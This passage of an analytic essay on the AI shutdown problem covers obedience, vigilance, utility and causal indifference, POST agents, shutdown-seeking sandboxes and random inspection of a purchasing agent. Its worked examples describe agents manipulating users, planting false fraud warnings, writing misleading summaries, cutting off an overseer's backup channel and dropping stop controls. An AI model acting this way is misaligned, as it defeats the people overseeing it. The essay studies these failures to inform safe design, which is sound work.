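$$P(S=0 \mid do(H=0)) = 1$$

Because of the $do$, the formula also covers requests the human never makes. Carey and Everitt also define a weaker property, obedience "on distribution", which requires only that the system never ignore a request the human does make. The difference matters when the system forecasts well. If the purchasing agent withheld every order it expected the supervisor to halt, it would have a perfect record of obeying halts even with the button disconnected. To find out whether the agent was obedient in the stronger sense, the supervisor would have to halt an order she had no reason to halt.

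Vigilance is a property of the human. She is vigilant if she asks for shutdown whenever, on what she knows, letting the system continue is worse than stopping it:

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid pa^H] < \mathbb{E}[U_{S=0} \mid pa^H] \implies H=0$$

Here $pa^H$ stands for the information she has. She can be vigilant by stopping the system every time, though better information lets her be vigilant with fewer stops.

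Caution means that people could shut the system down without ending up, on average, below an agreed neutral level:

$$\mathbb{E}[U_{S=0}] \geq 0$$

Without this condition, a system could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. In the contract example, the supervisor was vigilant when she left a bad contract running, because canceling would have cost her more. The agent would also have obeyed a cancellation. But the arrangement failed the caution condition, because either choice left her worse off than if the agent had never signed.

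Carey and Everitt call a system "shutdown instructable" if it is obedient and cautious and ensures that the human is vigilant. They prove in Proposition 6 that such a system leaves people, on average, no worse off than the neutral level. Where continuing would be worse than stopping, the human asks the system to stop and it does, so the result is the same as shutdown. In all other situations, continuing is at least as good as stopping. People therefore do at least as well on average as they would if the system always shut down, and caution ensures that always shutting down would leave them at or above the neutral level on average.

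This guarantee sets only a minimum, which can be low. The earlier orders are worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Suppose the agent can tell which are which but writes the same bland summary for all of them. The supervisor knows only the odds, so each order is worth 1 to her on average, and she is vigilant if she lets them all through. The agent obeys any halt, and halting costs nothing. All three conditions hold, yet the company averages 1 per order. With honest summaries, she could have halted the bad orders and raised the average to 7.

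### Stopping when needed, told or not

Shutdown instructability also has a practical drawback, which is that somebody has to watch the system all the time. Carey and Everitt therefore define an alternative. A system is "shutdown aligned" if it stops whenever stopping is better:

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid pa^H] < \mathbb{E}[U_{S=0} \mid pa^H] \implies P(S=0 \mid pa^H) = 1$$

Shutdown alignment applies under the same condition as vigilance, but it requires the system to stop, even if nobody tells it to. The purchasing agent met this requirement when it held the midnight order. Every shutdown instructable system is also shutdown aligned, and a cautious shutdown aligned system has the same floor as before.

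In Carey and Everitt's running example, a chatbot's training rewards it for the time people spend talking to it. Some users want the conversation and others don't. The chatbot can influence whether a user asks it to stop, and it can also ignore the request, for instance by opening a new chat window. Suppose a conversation is worth +1 to users who want it and −1 to those who don't, the two groups are the same size, and stopping is worth 0. If the chatbot doesn't influence what users ask for and does what they ask, the average value is 1/2, as Carey and Everitt report.

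Suppose a chatbot manipulates each user into asking for the opposite of what the user wants, then does the opposite of what the user asks. For example, a user who wants to leave asks to continue, and the chatbot stops. The average is again 1/2. This manipulate-and-invert policy is shutdown aligned because it stops whenever stopping is better, although it disobeys every request. The users count as vigilant because a user who would be better off leaving does no harm by asking to continue, since the chatbot is about to stop anyway. The policy fails to be shutdown instructable only because it is disobedient.

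Theorem 10 gives conditions under which a system can't get the right result by acting on the instruction it predicts. The system is shutdown aligned and cautious, doesn't shut down every time, and can reliably shut itself down. Whenever the human asks it to stop, or fails to ask when she should, the system can't rule out that stopping is better. Under these conditions, it has to keep her vigilant and follow the requests she actually makes, because it must stop whenever stopping is better and can't tell when that is without her.

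Only a perfect forecast removes this requirement. If the system predicts with 99.9% confidence that stopping is unnecessary and continues without listening to her, it will be wrong once in a thousand times, and the definition of shutdown alignment allows no misses. In practice, designers would probably accept a system that stops nearly every time it should, and under that slightly looser standard a very good forecaster could continue without listening to her.

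### When the overseer changes her mind

The manipulative chatbot gets the right result only as long as users want what it thinks they want. Suppose a user comes to care about being obeyed, so that the outcome is worth +1 if the chatbot does as it is told and −1 if it doesn't. The averages are then:

| What the chatbot does | User cares about the conversation | User cares about being obeyed |
|---|---|---|
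| Leaves users alone and obeys | 1/2 | 1 |
| Manipulates and inverts | 1/2 | −1 |
| Always shuts down | 0 | 0 |

Carey and Everitt call a system non-obstructive for a set of possible changes of mind if, after any of those changes, people still do at least as well as they would if the system shut down. A change of mind can affect both what people value and what they ask for. The idea comes from the AI researcher Alexander Turner, who suggested in 2020 that non-obstruction explains why people want corrigible systems. The manipulative chatbot is obstructive because it leaves people with −1, which is worse than the 0 they would get if it shut down. This example proves Proposition 15, that a shutdown aligned system can be obstructive.

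Carey and Everitt prove that a system is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive for every change of mind that leaves people vigilant (Theorem 14). Obedience protects people after a change of mind because an obedient system stops when the supervisor tells it to, whatever she has come to want. To prove the other direction, Carey and Everitt take a system that would ignore a request to stop in some situation, however unlikely, and describe a person who would make that request there and would be harmed by being ignored. If the harm is large enough, that person would be better off if the system had shut down.

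The person in the proof may be very unlike any real overseer, so the theorem doesn't show that a system with rare lapses will do much harm in practice. A good forecaster might also foresee many changes of mind. For example, an agent can learn that its supervisor always relaxes her rules in December. But suppose she reads a news report about forced labor at a supplier she has used for ten years, and she halts the next order. An obedient agent will stop. An agent that relies on its forecast has hundreds of approvals on record and no halts, so it may treat this halt as a slip. It could be right about 99.9% of her decisions and still be wrong about this one. Obedience works even if neither she nor the agent knows beforehand which decisions the forecast will get wrong.

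A similar problem arises when the system is wrong about how people respond to it. In another of Carey and Everitt's examples, a system can distort an operator's requests and then correct for the distortion. If it understands how the distortion works, people get slightly more than 2/3 on average. If it is wrong about the direction of the distortion, they get −2/3. A system that follows the requests without manipulating the operator gets people 2/3 in both cases.

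None of this counts against what the purchasing agent did at midnight. An obedient agent must stop when told, but it may also stop at other times. It can therefore stop an order because it predicts the supervisor would halt it, and still be fully obedient. Acting on predicted approval is different, because if the agent skips the two-hour queue when it is sure she would approve, she can no longer stop the order.

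Stopping early can still frustrate her. Suppose she used to reject unknown suppliers and now wants to try some, but the agent keeps dropping their orders before she sees them. Formally, the agent isn't obstructing her, though she would probably disagree. Non-obstruction compares her situation only with shutdown, so an agent that always shuts down passes automatically. The agent could avoid frustrating her by holding these orders and telling her about them, much as Harms would have a system go quiet but keep listening.

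### Values the system may have wrong

Carey and Everitt also propose an algorithm that picks the policy that earns the most reward among those that satisfy all three conditions. If any policy satisfies them, the algorithm will produce a shutdown instructable system. As they point out, the difficulty is that the formulas for vigilance and caution contain $U$, the human's true utility. Designers who could write down $U$ could build a system that maximizes it and would have much less need for instructions, since corrigibility was supposed to protect people when the system has their values wrong.

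Suppose the purchasing agent tried to apply the algorithm to plan B, using its own score of 9 instead of the plan's real worth of −15. It would calculate that letting the plan through is better than halting it. If the supervisor then failed to notice the problem, the agent would conclude that she is vigilant and that it has no reason to tell her more.

Obedience doesn't have this weakness. Its formula includes only the request and the shutdown, so people can test for it without agreeing on what they value. But they must define shutdown, which is easy for a machine that can be unplugged and much harder for a system that runs an electricity network or has passed its work on to other agents.

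For the other two conditions, Carey and Everitt suggest methods that don't require full knowledge of human values. AI advisers could debate a plan in front of the overseer, designers could train the system to explain the consequences of what it proposes, and tools for inspecting its internal workings might detect lies. Penalties for large or irreversible effects could make a system more cautious. Carey and Everitt expect some of these methods to fall short, since their theorem requires vigilance with probability one, and they leave open how close a real overseer must come to that. Whether a system is shutdown instructable also depends on who oversees it. If the supervisor leaves and her replacement reads the summaries less carefully, the same system may no longer be shutdown instructable.

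## The view that a system should have no reason to use its prediction

Carey and Everitt's algorithm needs a formula for what people value, which nobody has. An older family of proposals doesn't need one. The designers let the agent predict its supervisor's actions as well as it can, but they set its goals so that it gains nothing by changing what she does. Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, put forward the best known of these proposals, utility indifference, in 2010.

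### Paying the agent what a halt costs it

In the earlier example, a fixed reward for a halt had to fall between 9 and 10 if the agent could forecast perfectly, and the right amount changed with every order. Utility indifference calculates a separate reward for each action the agent might take.

Soares and colleagues analyzed a version with two utility functions. The normal one, $U_N$, scores how well the agent does its job. The shutdown one, $U_S$, scores how properly it stops. If nobody presses the button, the agent gets $U_N$. If someone does, it gets $U_S$ plus a correction that depends on its first act, $a$:

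$$f(a) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press}; a] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press}; a]$$

The first term pays the agent what it would have expected to get if nobody had pressed, which removes its reason to prevent a press. The second takes away what it expects to earn by shutting down, which removes its reason to cause one. If someone presses, the agent therefore expects

$$\mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press}; a] + f(a) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press}; a]$$

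This is exactly what it expects if nobody presses. Since the two cases are worth the same, their probabilities drop out, and the overall value of an act is

$$\mathbb{E}[U; a] = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press}; a]$$

Theorem 4 follows directly. Of any two acts, the agent prefers the one that scores higher on $U_N$ given that nobody presses, and it won't give up any $U_N$ to change the chance of a press. It still shuts down when someone presses, because by then its first act has already set the correction and only $U_S$ can affect what it does next.

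Under utility indifference, a halt gives the purchasing agent the same utility it would have received if the order had gone through. That is 10 if it submits the order whole, and 9 if it splits the order or adds a suspicious item. Because these values don't depend on the chance of a halt, the agent submits the order whole. For an order worth 40, a halt would give the agent 40.

By Theorem 5, such an agent chooses its first act exactly as an ordinary $U_N$-maximizer would if it believed nobody would press the button. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, explain the equivalence with a bet. Someone who is certain that a coin will land tails will bet on tails at any odds. So will someone who gets a fixed sum on heads regardless of how they bet, because their bet affects what they receive only if the coin lands tails. Similarly, the purchasing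 agent can predict a halt, and report that prediction if asked, while planning as if no halt were coming.

Of the three plans, an agent that steers around the supervisor proposes plan B, and the company loses 15. An indifferent agent proposes plan A, which it scores highest, even though it is nearly sure she will halt it. She does, and the company loses nothing.

But if plan B weren't available, an agent that wanted to avoid a halt would choose plan C, and the company would gain 10. The indifferent agent would still propose A. Utility indifference removes the agent's incentive to evade the supervisor, but it also removes the deterrent effect of her veto. Of the 100 orders in the earlier example, all 26 that she would halt now reach her queue. She may notice that she has been halting 8 good orders by mistake, but she also has to catch the 18 bad ones herself, including on Friday afternoons.

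### The coin and the mechanical arm

Soares and colleagues found a flaw in this scheme and illustrate it with a coin toss. $U_N$ assigns 10 to heads and 0 to tails. The agent can either watch the coin or build a mechanical arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails. By Theorem 4, the agent values each act at its expected $U_N$ given that nothing presses the button.

If the agent only watches, the button has no connection with the coin, so the chance of heads given no press is one half:

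$$0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 0 = 5$$

If it builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the chance of heads given no press is 1:

$$1 \times 10 + 0 \times 0 = 10$$

When the coin lands tails, the arm presses the button, the agent shuts down, and the correction raises its score to 10 there too. So the agent builds the arm. The only real change is that the agent now shuts down whenever the coin lands tails, which still happens half the time.

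This is managing the news, because the arm makes an unpressed button a sign of heads without making heads any more likely. The same reasoning would lead the agent to remove an arm that pressed the button on heads. If its programmers tended to shut it down after something that counted as very good news by $U_N$, it would have an incentive to change that tendency. If it couldn't reach the button, it could commit to doing damage whenever things went badly so that someone would press the button for it, and an agent that predicts people well would know how much damage that takes.

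A purchasing agent could do something similar without building anything. Suppose an order is worth 10 if the supplier's price holds and 2 if it rises, and both are equally likely. Submitting it normally is then worth 6 on average. The agent could set its software to attach a false fraud warning whenever the price rises, knowing that the supervisor always halts orders with fraud warnings. Given that she doesn't halt the order, the price must have held, so the agent now values the order at 10.

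Soares and colleagues compare this reasoning to evidential decision theory, but the comparison isn't exact. An evidential theorist who only wanted heads would see no point in the arm, since the coin is no more likely to land heads if the arm exists. The agent goes wrong because its reward depends on the probability of heads given that nothing pressed the button.

Other early versions have related problems. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes an agent that always weighs its two goals as if the chance of a press were 25%, whatever the real chance is. In its example, an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting Earth, so the agent takes control of the button and commits to pressing it if and only if the asteroid hits. The agent then acts as if it had cut the risk of impact to 25%. An agent that uses the real chance of a press instead never settles on a plan. Once it adopts the plan above,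 the chance of a press is 99%, which makes the opposite plan, pressing if and only if the asteroid misses, look better. Under that plan the chance of a press is 1%, which makes the first plan look better again.

### Intervening on the button

The fix is to calculate the agent's reward using an intervention on the button instead of an observation of it. Once an intervention has set the button, the button's state no longer gives any information about the coin.

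| | Expected $U_N$, given no press | Expected $U_N$, if an intervention prevents a press |
|---|---|---|
| Watch the coin | 5 | 5 |
| Build the arm | 10 | 5 |

The arm no longer gains the agent anything, and if building it costs even a little, the agent won't build it. Carey and Everitt call this approach causal indifference and credit it to the researcher Jessica Taylor, who proposed it in 2016. In their formulation, the agent maximizes

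$$\mathbb{E}[U_N \mid do(\text{no press})] + \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid do(\text{press})]$$

They class this as a path-specific objective, meaning one that excludes an agent's effects through certain causal routes. Here it excludes the agent's effect on the button.

The intervention also fixes a problem that arises only when forecasts are perfect. If the agent is certain that the supervisor will halt an order, the probability that she doesn't is zero, so the expected value conditional on her not halting it is undefined. Carey and Everitt's result about ordinary utility indifference therefore has to assume that halting and not halting both always remain possible. Their result about causal indifference doesn't need this assumption, because the expected value under an intervention that prevents the halt is defined even when the halt is certain.

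### What indifference costs

An example from an online discussion of the problem shows the benefits and drawbacks of ordinary utility indifference. Bob is walking through London to Tower Bridge and will get £1 for every minute left until midnight when he arrives. Alice carries a radio button that changes his destination to St Paul's Cathedral. If someone presses it when Bob is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 minutes from the cathedral, he gets an extra £10 to make up for the longer walk. He therefore has no reason to grab the button, hide from Alice or try to influence her.

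He also has no reason to prepare for a change of destination. Suppose another route to the bridge takes one minute longer but passes so near the cathedral that it would save him 15 minutes if Alice pressed the button. If she is as likely to press it as not, that route saves 7 minutes on average. Bob won't take it, because his pay always depends on how far he is from the bridge, and the longer route would cost him £1 whether or not she pressed the button. Even if he knew that Alice would press it at three o'clock, he would keep hurrying toward the bridge until then.

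With causal indifference, Bob does prepare, because both destinations count in his reward. But they count equally, however likely Alice is to press the button. The longer route adds 1 minute on the way to the bridge and saves 15 on the way to the cathedral, so he takes it. He would take it even if Alice pressed the button only once in a hundred walks, although it would then add about 0.8 minutes on average. His forecast gives him no reason to influence Alice, but he also can't use it to judge how much preparation is worthwhile.

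Lack of preparation is more serious when the agent creates other systems. Soares and colleagues imagine a construction project in which the agent writes the software for heavy machinery. Let's say that making the machinery stop on command takes a little extra programming, which lowers $U_N$ from 10 to 9.99. Without it, pressing the button would leave the machinery running, and $U_S$ would be −1,000 instead of 0. If someone presses, the agent's total reward without the extra programming is

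$$-1{,}000 + [10 - (-1{,}000)] = 10$$

With it, the total is 9.99, so the agent skips the programming. The correction subtracts $U_S$, which cancels the agent's loss from any disaster that its own choices add to a shutdown. Theorem 6 states generally that such an agent prefers even the smallest gain in $U_N$ to any improvement in how well it shuts down.

The agent may also lose its off switch when it rewrites its code, because it has no reason to put effort into keeping the switch. Carey considered a version that sets the compensating reward only once the agent reaches a state where someone can press the switch. Such an agent may still have a reason to avoid that state, or to turn itself into an agent without a switch.

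Under causal indifference, the agent correctly makes the machinery stoppable, because the two terms of the formula add up to 10 − 1,000 = −990 without the extra programming and to 9.99 with it.

### What causal indifference leaves open

Taylor's *two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* simulates the intervention with a hidden mechanism that has a tiny chance of jamming the button and an equal chance of pressing it. The agent's score counts only in those two cases. In both, trying to press or guard the button makes no difference, so the agent has no reason to do either.

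Caring only about such rare cases distorts the agent's other decisions. Suppose the supervisor presses the halt button for 30% of orders, and someone offers the agent a bet that pays $1 if she presses it and the order goes out anyway. The bet is nearly worthless because the button almost always works. But the agent's normal goal counts only when the button jams, and the supervisor presses it in 30% of those cases, so the agent would pay up to 30 cents for the bet. Anyone who understood how its goals worked could take its money this way, even if its forecasts were excellent.

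The other problem is worse. If the supervisor's halt button jammed, she would try something else, probably phoning the bank. The agent plans for the case where the button has jammed, so it has a reason to make sure she can't reach the bank, or to persuade her not to call. It can't tell beforehand whether the button will jam, so it would weaken this backup even when the button works. The more accurately it predicts what she would do after a failed halt, the more thoroughly it can weaken the backup.

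An agent can also weaken oversight without trying to. Carey and Everitt describe a system that can earn a little extra reward through an act that also makes its operator miss some shutdowns she would have wanted. Both kinds of indifferent agent take the act, and the operator ends up with −1/4 on average, when shutting the system down would have given her 0. Similarly, a purchasing agent might write bland summaries because they are quicker, and its supervisor would then miss bad orders even though the agent gained nothing from her missing them. Carey and Everitt prove that causal indifference makes an agent shutdown instructable, but the proof assumes that indifference to a shutdown request is enough to keep the human vigilant, and that assumption fails in their example.

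### Whether the narrow problem was already solved

Researchers still disagree about how much of the shutdown problem these methods solve. The person who gave the London example argues that indifference, with a known fix for the problem of managing the news, fully solves the narrow problem of switching an agent between two goals at any moment without giving it a reason to control the switch. Arbital lists the problem as open. *ShutdownMod* (2026), a paper on testing how AI systems respond to shutdown requests, still describes the designs as proposals.

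Part of the disagreement is about what the narrow problem includes. Arbital's version also requires the agent to want to keep the button when it modifies itself or builds successors, and Bob has no such wish. If the problem is only to leave the button alone, indifference seems to solve it in theory. The remaining difficulties involve everything connected to the button, such as the machinery, the call to the bank and the supervisor's attention.

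A commenter on Arbital's page objects to the whole approach, arguing that a system should accept correction because it recognizes that it might be mistaken, and that indifference treats only the symptoms of a system that doesn't. That seems fair, but indifference has the advantage here of not depending on the agent being uncertain about anything. In the off-switch game, the agent's incentive to wait came from its uncertainty, so that incentive shrank to nothing as the forecast improved.

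It applies only to a switch between goals that the designers fixed beforehand. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) warns that an agent that learns new goals from people's corrections gains an incentive to manipulate people into making changes, even dangerous ones, that remove obstacles to a higher score.

### Rewards that the agent can't influence

Armstrong and O'Rourke describe another method, which ties the reward to something outside the agent's control. In their example, a robot hands out wristbands to adults at the door of a concert and later serves drinks to anyone wearing one. Half the guests are underage, and the robot can judge a guest's age correctly from appearance two times in three. Human staff check only 1% of guests. The robot earns about 0.5 per guest if it gives wristbands only to those who look old enough, but 0.99 if it gives one to everybody, because it can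 sell more drinks.

The fix is to base the reward for each drink on whether the guest would have had a wristband if the robot had checked everyone's ID. The robot can't change that, because it depends only on the guest's age. With this reward, the robot gives wristbands and drinks only to guests it believes are adults.

For the purchasing agent, this would mean rewarding it for orders that the supervisor would have approved if it had always shown her the whole file. The agent would then gain nothing by misleading her, and a perfect forecast would only help it work out what she would have said. But her actual decisions would no longer determine its reward, and Armstrong and O'Rourke note that this method is unsuitable when people want to use the event itself to control the agent.

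Armstrong's counterfactual oracle (2017) applies the idea to a system that only answers questions. Occasionally a random process erases the answer before anyone reads it, and the system earns a reward for accuracy only then. It therefore answers as if nobody will read the answer, and has no reason to use its answers to influence people. Asked how many orders the supervisor will halt next month, it would predict how many she will halt if she never sees the prediction. This avoids the circularity of a forecast that takes account of its own effects, but the prediction will be too low if reading it makes her stricter.

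Some learning systems don't learn to avoid being interrupted, for a simpler reason. In 2016, Laurent Orseau and Armstrong studied such systems, which they called safely interruptible agents. According to Arbital's summary, Q-learning, a common method, already has this property. A Q-learner rates each situation by the best action available in it, so an interruption doesn't lower its rating of the situation where it was interrupted. A related method, Sarsa, rates situations by what actually followed, so it can learn to avoid situations where people interrupt it. A small change to Sarsa corrects this.

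Arbital attributes the results to the Q-learner's inability to represent being interrupted, which leaves it with no prediction to misuse. We can infer little from these results about the purchasing agent, which understands what the halt button does.

### No preference between longer and shorter runs

Indifference has to be exact, because if the purchasing agent is indifferent between stopping on Friday and working another week, one extra point for the longer run would make it prefer to keep working. Elliott Thornley instead proposes an agent that has no preference between runs of different lengths. It prefers 10 points to 9 if both runs end on Friday, or if both last another week. But it has no preference between 10 points in the longer run and 6 in the shorter one, even if the 10 is raised to 11.

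This proposal responds to Thornley's 2024 theorems about agents that care whether someone presses the button. Thornley calls the condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. In a 2025 paper on POST-agency, Thornley combines POST with some further conditions to derive an agent that maximizes expected utility but ignores the probability of each trajectory length.

Suppose the supervisor will decide on Friday whether to end the agent's trial. If the agent gives her an honest report on its performance, there is a 30% chance that she lets the trial continue. Spending a day polishing a flattering report would raise the chance to 90%, but the agent would lose that day's work whether the trial ended on Friday or continued. The flattering report is worse for either length of run, so a POST agent writes the honest one.

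The argument works only if both outcomes are possible whichever report the agent writes. If the agent's forecast is perfect, it may know that the supervisor will end the trial after an honest report and extend it after a flattering one. A POST agent has no preference between a shorter run and a longer one, so it could then write either report. Some uncertainty about the supervisor therefore seems to be part of what keeps the agent honest. In practice there will usually be some, since she might fall ill or the company might change its plans, but a very accurate forecaster will have little.

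Training can produce something like this behavior in simple settings. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents to collect coins on a small grid, where moving onto a certain square postponed the end of the game. They scored the agents on neutrality, which is highest when an agent chooses each possible game length equally often, and on usefulness, which is the share of the available coins an agent collects, given the game's length. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both.

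Thorstad argues that the method makes agents worse at their tasks. If a short game yields 1 coin and a long one yields 100, an ordinary agent learns to postpone the end and collects 100. A fully neutral agent postpones it only half the time and averages 50.5, yet it still gets a perfect score for usefulness. Thorstad compares this agent to someone who reasons that he will be better off not having paid his taxes, whether or not he goes to jail for evasion. The student who saw no point in studying made the same mistake, but here the designers build it into the agent on purpose. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from the ordinary meaning of "usefulness".

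According to Thorstad, the drawback might be acceptable if agents were otherwise likely to resist shutdown in dangerous situations, but researchers haven't shown that they are. The size of the drawback also depends on the agent's job. An agent that orders office supplies rarely needs to extend its own run, and a person can renew its server contract. A ten-year research program could suffer greatly if the agent managing it didn't care whether it got to finish.

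### Making shutdown the goal

The shutdown-seeking approach drops the requirement that the system not want anyone to press the button. Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson (2025), among others, have proposed giving an AI system the goal of being shut down. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, develops the idea as a failsafe. The system's main goal is to shut down quickly and without disturbing anything else, and its secondary goal is to be useful. As long as it can't reach the off switch, the best it can do is work on its task.

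Conitzer puts the system inside two nested sandboxes, which are closed computing environments. The outer one is as secure as the designers can make it. The inner one is deliberately weak, so that any dangerous ability would also let the system break out and reach a shutdown button just outside. For example, the designers could set up a website that opens the inner sandbox as soon as anyone visits it. A system that gained unrestricted internet access would go straight to that website and then switch itself off.

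If a system like this could predict people perfectly, an obvious strategy would be to alarm its overseers until they shut it down. Conitzer proposes giving it an easier way to shut down. If designers worry that a system could manipulate people, they can add puzzles about what people believe and intend. Solving one would open the inner sandbox, and should be easier than manipulating anyone. A system that could predict its overseers well enough to be dangerous would then solve a puzzle and shut down.

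This makes the ability to predict people a trigger for shutdown, which is awkward when that ability is also useful. A purchasing agent that can predict which orders its supervisor will reject saves her time. If it could also solve the puzzles, it would switch itself off as soon as it was deployed. The company would then be tempted to make the puzzles harder and try again, which worries Conitzer. Another worry is that people might depend on a system for years before it solves the puzzles and shuts down.

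Conitzer gives an informal proof that the scheme would prevent dangerous systems, but the proof rests on strong assumptions. Any system with dangerous abilities must also be able to break out of the inner sandbox. Abilities must grow gradually enough that developers test a system that can break out but isn't yet dangerous before they build a dangerous one. The earlier system must go straight for the button, and people must then stop building more powerful ones.

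A system that wants to be shut down might also reason about similar systems. Under evidential or functional decision theory, it might first help them shut down, because helping them would be a sign that they would help it. Conitzer suggests wording the goal as shutting down without help from other AI systems, which might be enough to prevent this.

### Ranking deference above the task

The remaining design rewards the system for waiting. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) replaces a single goal with five, in order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding large or irreversible effects, and doing the task. The system adds up its scores on all five, but it weights the higher goals so heavily that success at the lower ones can't make up for failing at a higher one.

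With weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1, for example, the conditions of Nayebi's Theorem 1 hold if the task score runs from −1 to 1. The system scores +1 on deference for proposing an action and waiting, and −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off. Waiting therefore gains it 7 × 2 = 14 compared with acting at once. The most it could gain on truth, low impact and the task by acting at once is

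$$4 \times 2 + 3 \times 1 + 1 \times 2 = 13$$

Waiting leaves the off switch working, so the second goal gives it no reason to act either. It always waits.

This result holds even with a perfect forecast, because the system earns its 14 points for waiting whether or not it already knows what the supervisor will say. Nayebi notes that the result also holds whatever each side knows and however often the human makes mistakes, so it covers the cases where Garber and colleagues found that a system does better by acting without asking.

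The designers still have to get the system to learn these goals accurately. Nayebi proves that the chance of failure in a single round grows at most in proportion to the errors in the learned goals and in the system's planning. With the weights above, a combined error of 0.03 means a failure rate of at most 7%.

Nayebi extends the guarantee to many rounds, but the theorem as stated requires each of three safety margins to be larger than $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest score possible in a round, where $\gamma$ is the weight on the next round relative to this one. The margin for low impact is always less than a quarter of that largest score, because the three goals above it have larger weights, so the condition can hold only if $\gamma$ is below 1/9. A system that gave next week less than a ninth of the weight of this week would be a poor choice for a long project, and the theorem doesn't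 cover systems that give the future more weight. Nayebi also proves that no general test can determine whether an arbitrary system that someone has tampered with will ever violate the safety goals, although checks over a limited period are feasible.

Ranked goals also leave the system free to use its forecast when it decides what to propose. The purchasing agent could pick plan B because it predicted the supervisor would allow it, describe the plan using only true statements, and wait the full two hours for her approval. The goal of avoiding large effects might rule out some plans like B, but an overpriced order from a mediocre supplier is neither large nor irreversible. Nayebi's proof that people benefit assumes a vigilant overseer, but even a vigilant supervisor could approve plan B if the summary left out the facts that would have changed her mind.

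## Would unpredictable overseers help?

The purchasing agent can get plan B approved because it can predict what the supervisor will let through. So far she has done nothing to make her decisions harder to predict. She could pick some orders at random for closer review, act on information the agent doesn't have, or share the job with colleagues. These measures wouldn't improve the agent's goals, but they might make its predictions less certain.

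### Predicting the odds and predicting the draw

In the earlier die-roll example, the agent knew the odds of a close inspection but not which orders would get one. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with rock-paper-scissors. Bob sends a robot to play for him, and Alice can pay to simulate it first. The robot uses a random number generator to play each move a third of the time. Alice learns nothing useful if the simulation gives her only these odds, but she wins every game if it also gives her the generator's next output.

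In this example a person simulates a machine. The roles are reversed in AI oversight, where the system simulates the overseer and the overseer might want to randomize.

The timing of the random draw also matters. Suppose Bob rolls a die at home and then sends a robot that can only play rock. Alice can now learn that the robot will play rock, even from a simulation that gives only its odds. Similarly, if a supervisor draws up a random schedule on Monday and keeps it in her calendar, the agent could find it. If she draws only after the agent has submitted an order, the agent can't find the result while drafting the order because it doesn't exist yet.

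### When being predictable is an advantage

Kovařík and colleagues focus mainly on cases where prediction could help both sides. In their central example, Bob's robot asks Alice to lend $100,000. If she lends it and the robot cooperates, Alice and Bob each gain $20,000. If the robot defects, Bob keeps her $100,000. If Alice can't predict the robot, she refuses, because Bob would gain more by sending one that defects.

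*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, an earlier paper by Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), covers simulations that reveal the actual move. If simulating costs $2,000, the two sides can settle into a pattern where the robot defects only 2% of the time and Alice simulates it 80% of the time, otherwise lending without checking. Both do better than if she had walked away.

This stops working if Alice can learn only the odds. Bob can replace a robot that always cooperates with one that cooperates 99% of the time, since lending would still be worthwhile for her. He can keep lowering the rate to 83.3%, where she only breaks even on the loan. She then can't recover the $2,000, so she doesn't simulate, and without simulating she walks away.

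Now suppose the roles are switched, and the purchasing agent has made a mistake and must decide whether to report it. Both sides gain if the supervisor just fixes the mistake, but she may be tempted to revoke the agent's permissions as well. If the agent could predict her actual response, it would report the mistake whenever she wasn't going to revoke them. If it could learn only the odds, she could revoke them just often enough that it would gain nothing by reporting.

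Kovařík and colleagues prove a general version of this in Theorem 5.1. If the simulated party sees the other's action before responding, as a supervisor does, paying to learn only the odds creates no new equilibrium that is better for both sides. The theorem assumes that the simulated party never picks a response when another would be better for both. Giving Alice the option of a smaller, safer loan can restore cooperation, but only if the robot can't tell which loan she has made.

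Complete predictability can also destroy trust. In another of their examples, Bob must protect his profits with a password. If Alice could predict even his random choices, she could work out the password and steal the money, so he would refuse to deal with her.

### How often she has to look

The supervisor's main reason to be unpredictable is to deter misconduct. Game theorists study this problem as the inspection game, in which an inspector with limited resources checks on someone who has an incentive to break the rules. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) lists arms control, tax auditing and fare evasion among the game's applications.

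As an illustration, suppose that misconduct gains the purchasing agent 1 if nobody reviews the order, and costs it 4 if the supervisor reviews the order and stops it. She reviews a share $p$ of orders at random. If the agent knows only $p$, misconduct is worth

$$(1-p) \times 1 - p \times 4$$

to it. This is negative once $p$ is above 20%, so reviewing slightly more than one order in five is enough to deter it.

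The supervisor doesn't have to keep her review rate secret. Von Stengel describes an inspector who commits to a rate in advance and uses a "roulette wheel" to decide when to inspect. Suppose the supervisor loses 1 for each review and 10 for each unreviewed act of misconduct. Without a commitment, she would stop reviewing if the agent always behaved, and the agent would then misbehave. In equilibrium she reviews 20% of orders, the agent misbehaves in 10% of them, and she loses an average of 1 per order. If she commits to reviewing slightly more than 20%, the agent behaves and she loses only about 0.2 per order, all from reviews.

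The 20% depends only on the agent's possible gains and losses. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) explains that each side's equilibrium odds in these games depend only on the other side's payoffs. If the supervisor lost 100 instead of 10 from unreviewed misconduct, then without a commitment she would still review 20% of orders, and the agent would misbehave in only 1% of all orders. But if a single act of misconduct gained the agent 1,000 instead of 1, the supervisor would have to review 99.6% of orders. Random review is therefore better suited to small, repeated misconduct than to one act that could ruin the company.

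A fixed number of reviews works less well than a fixed rate if the agent can count the reviews. Suppose the supervisor has one review to use on two orders. She should use it on the first order with probability 1/6, according to von Stengel's formula. The agent behaves on the first order, but if she used her review on it, the agent misbehaves on the second. If she reviews each order independently with a probability of just over 20%, she averages only about 0.4 reviews per pair and the agent never misbehaves.

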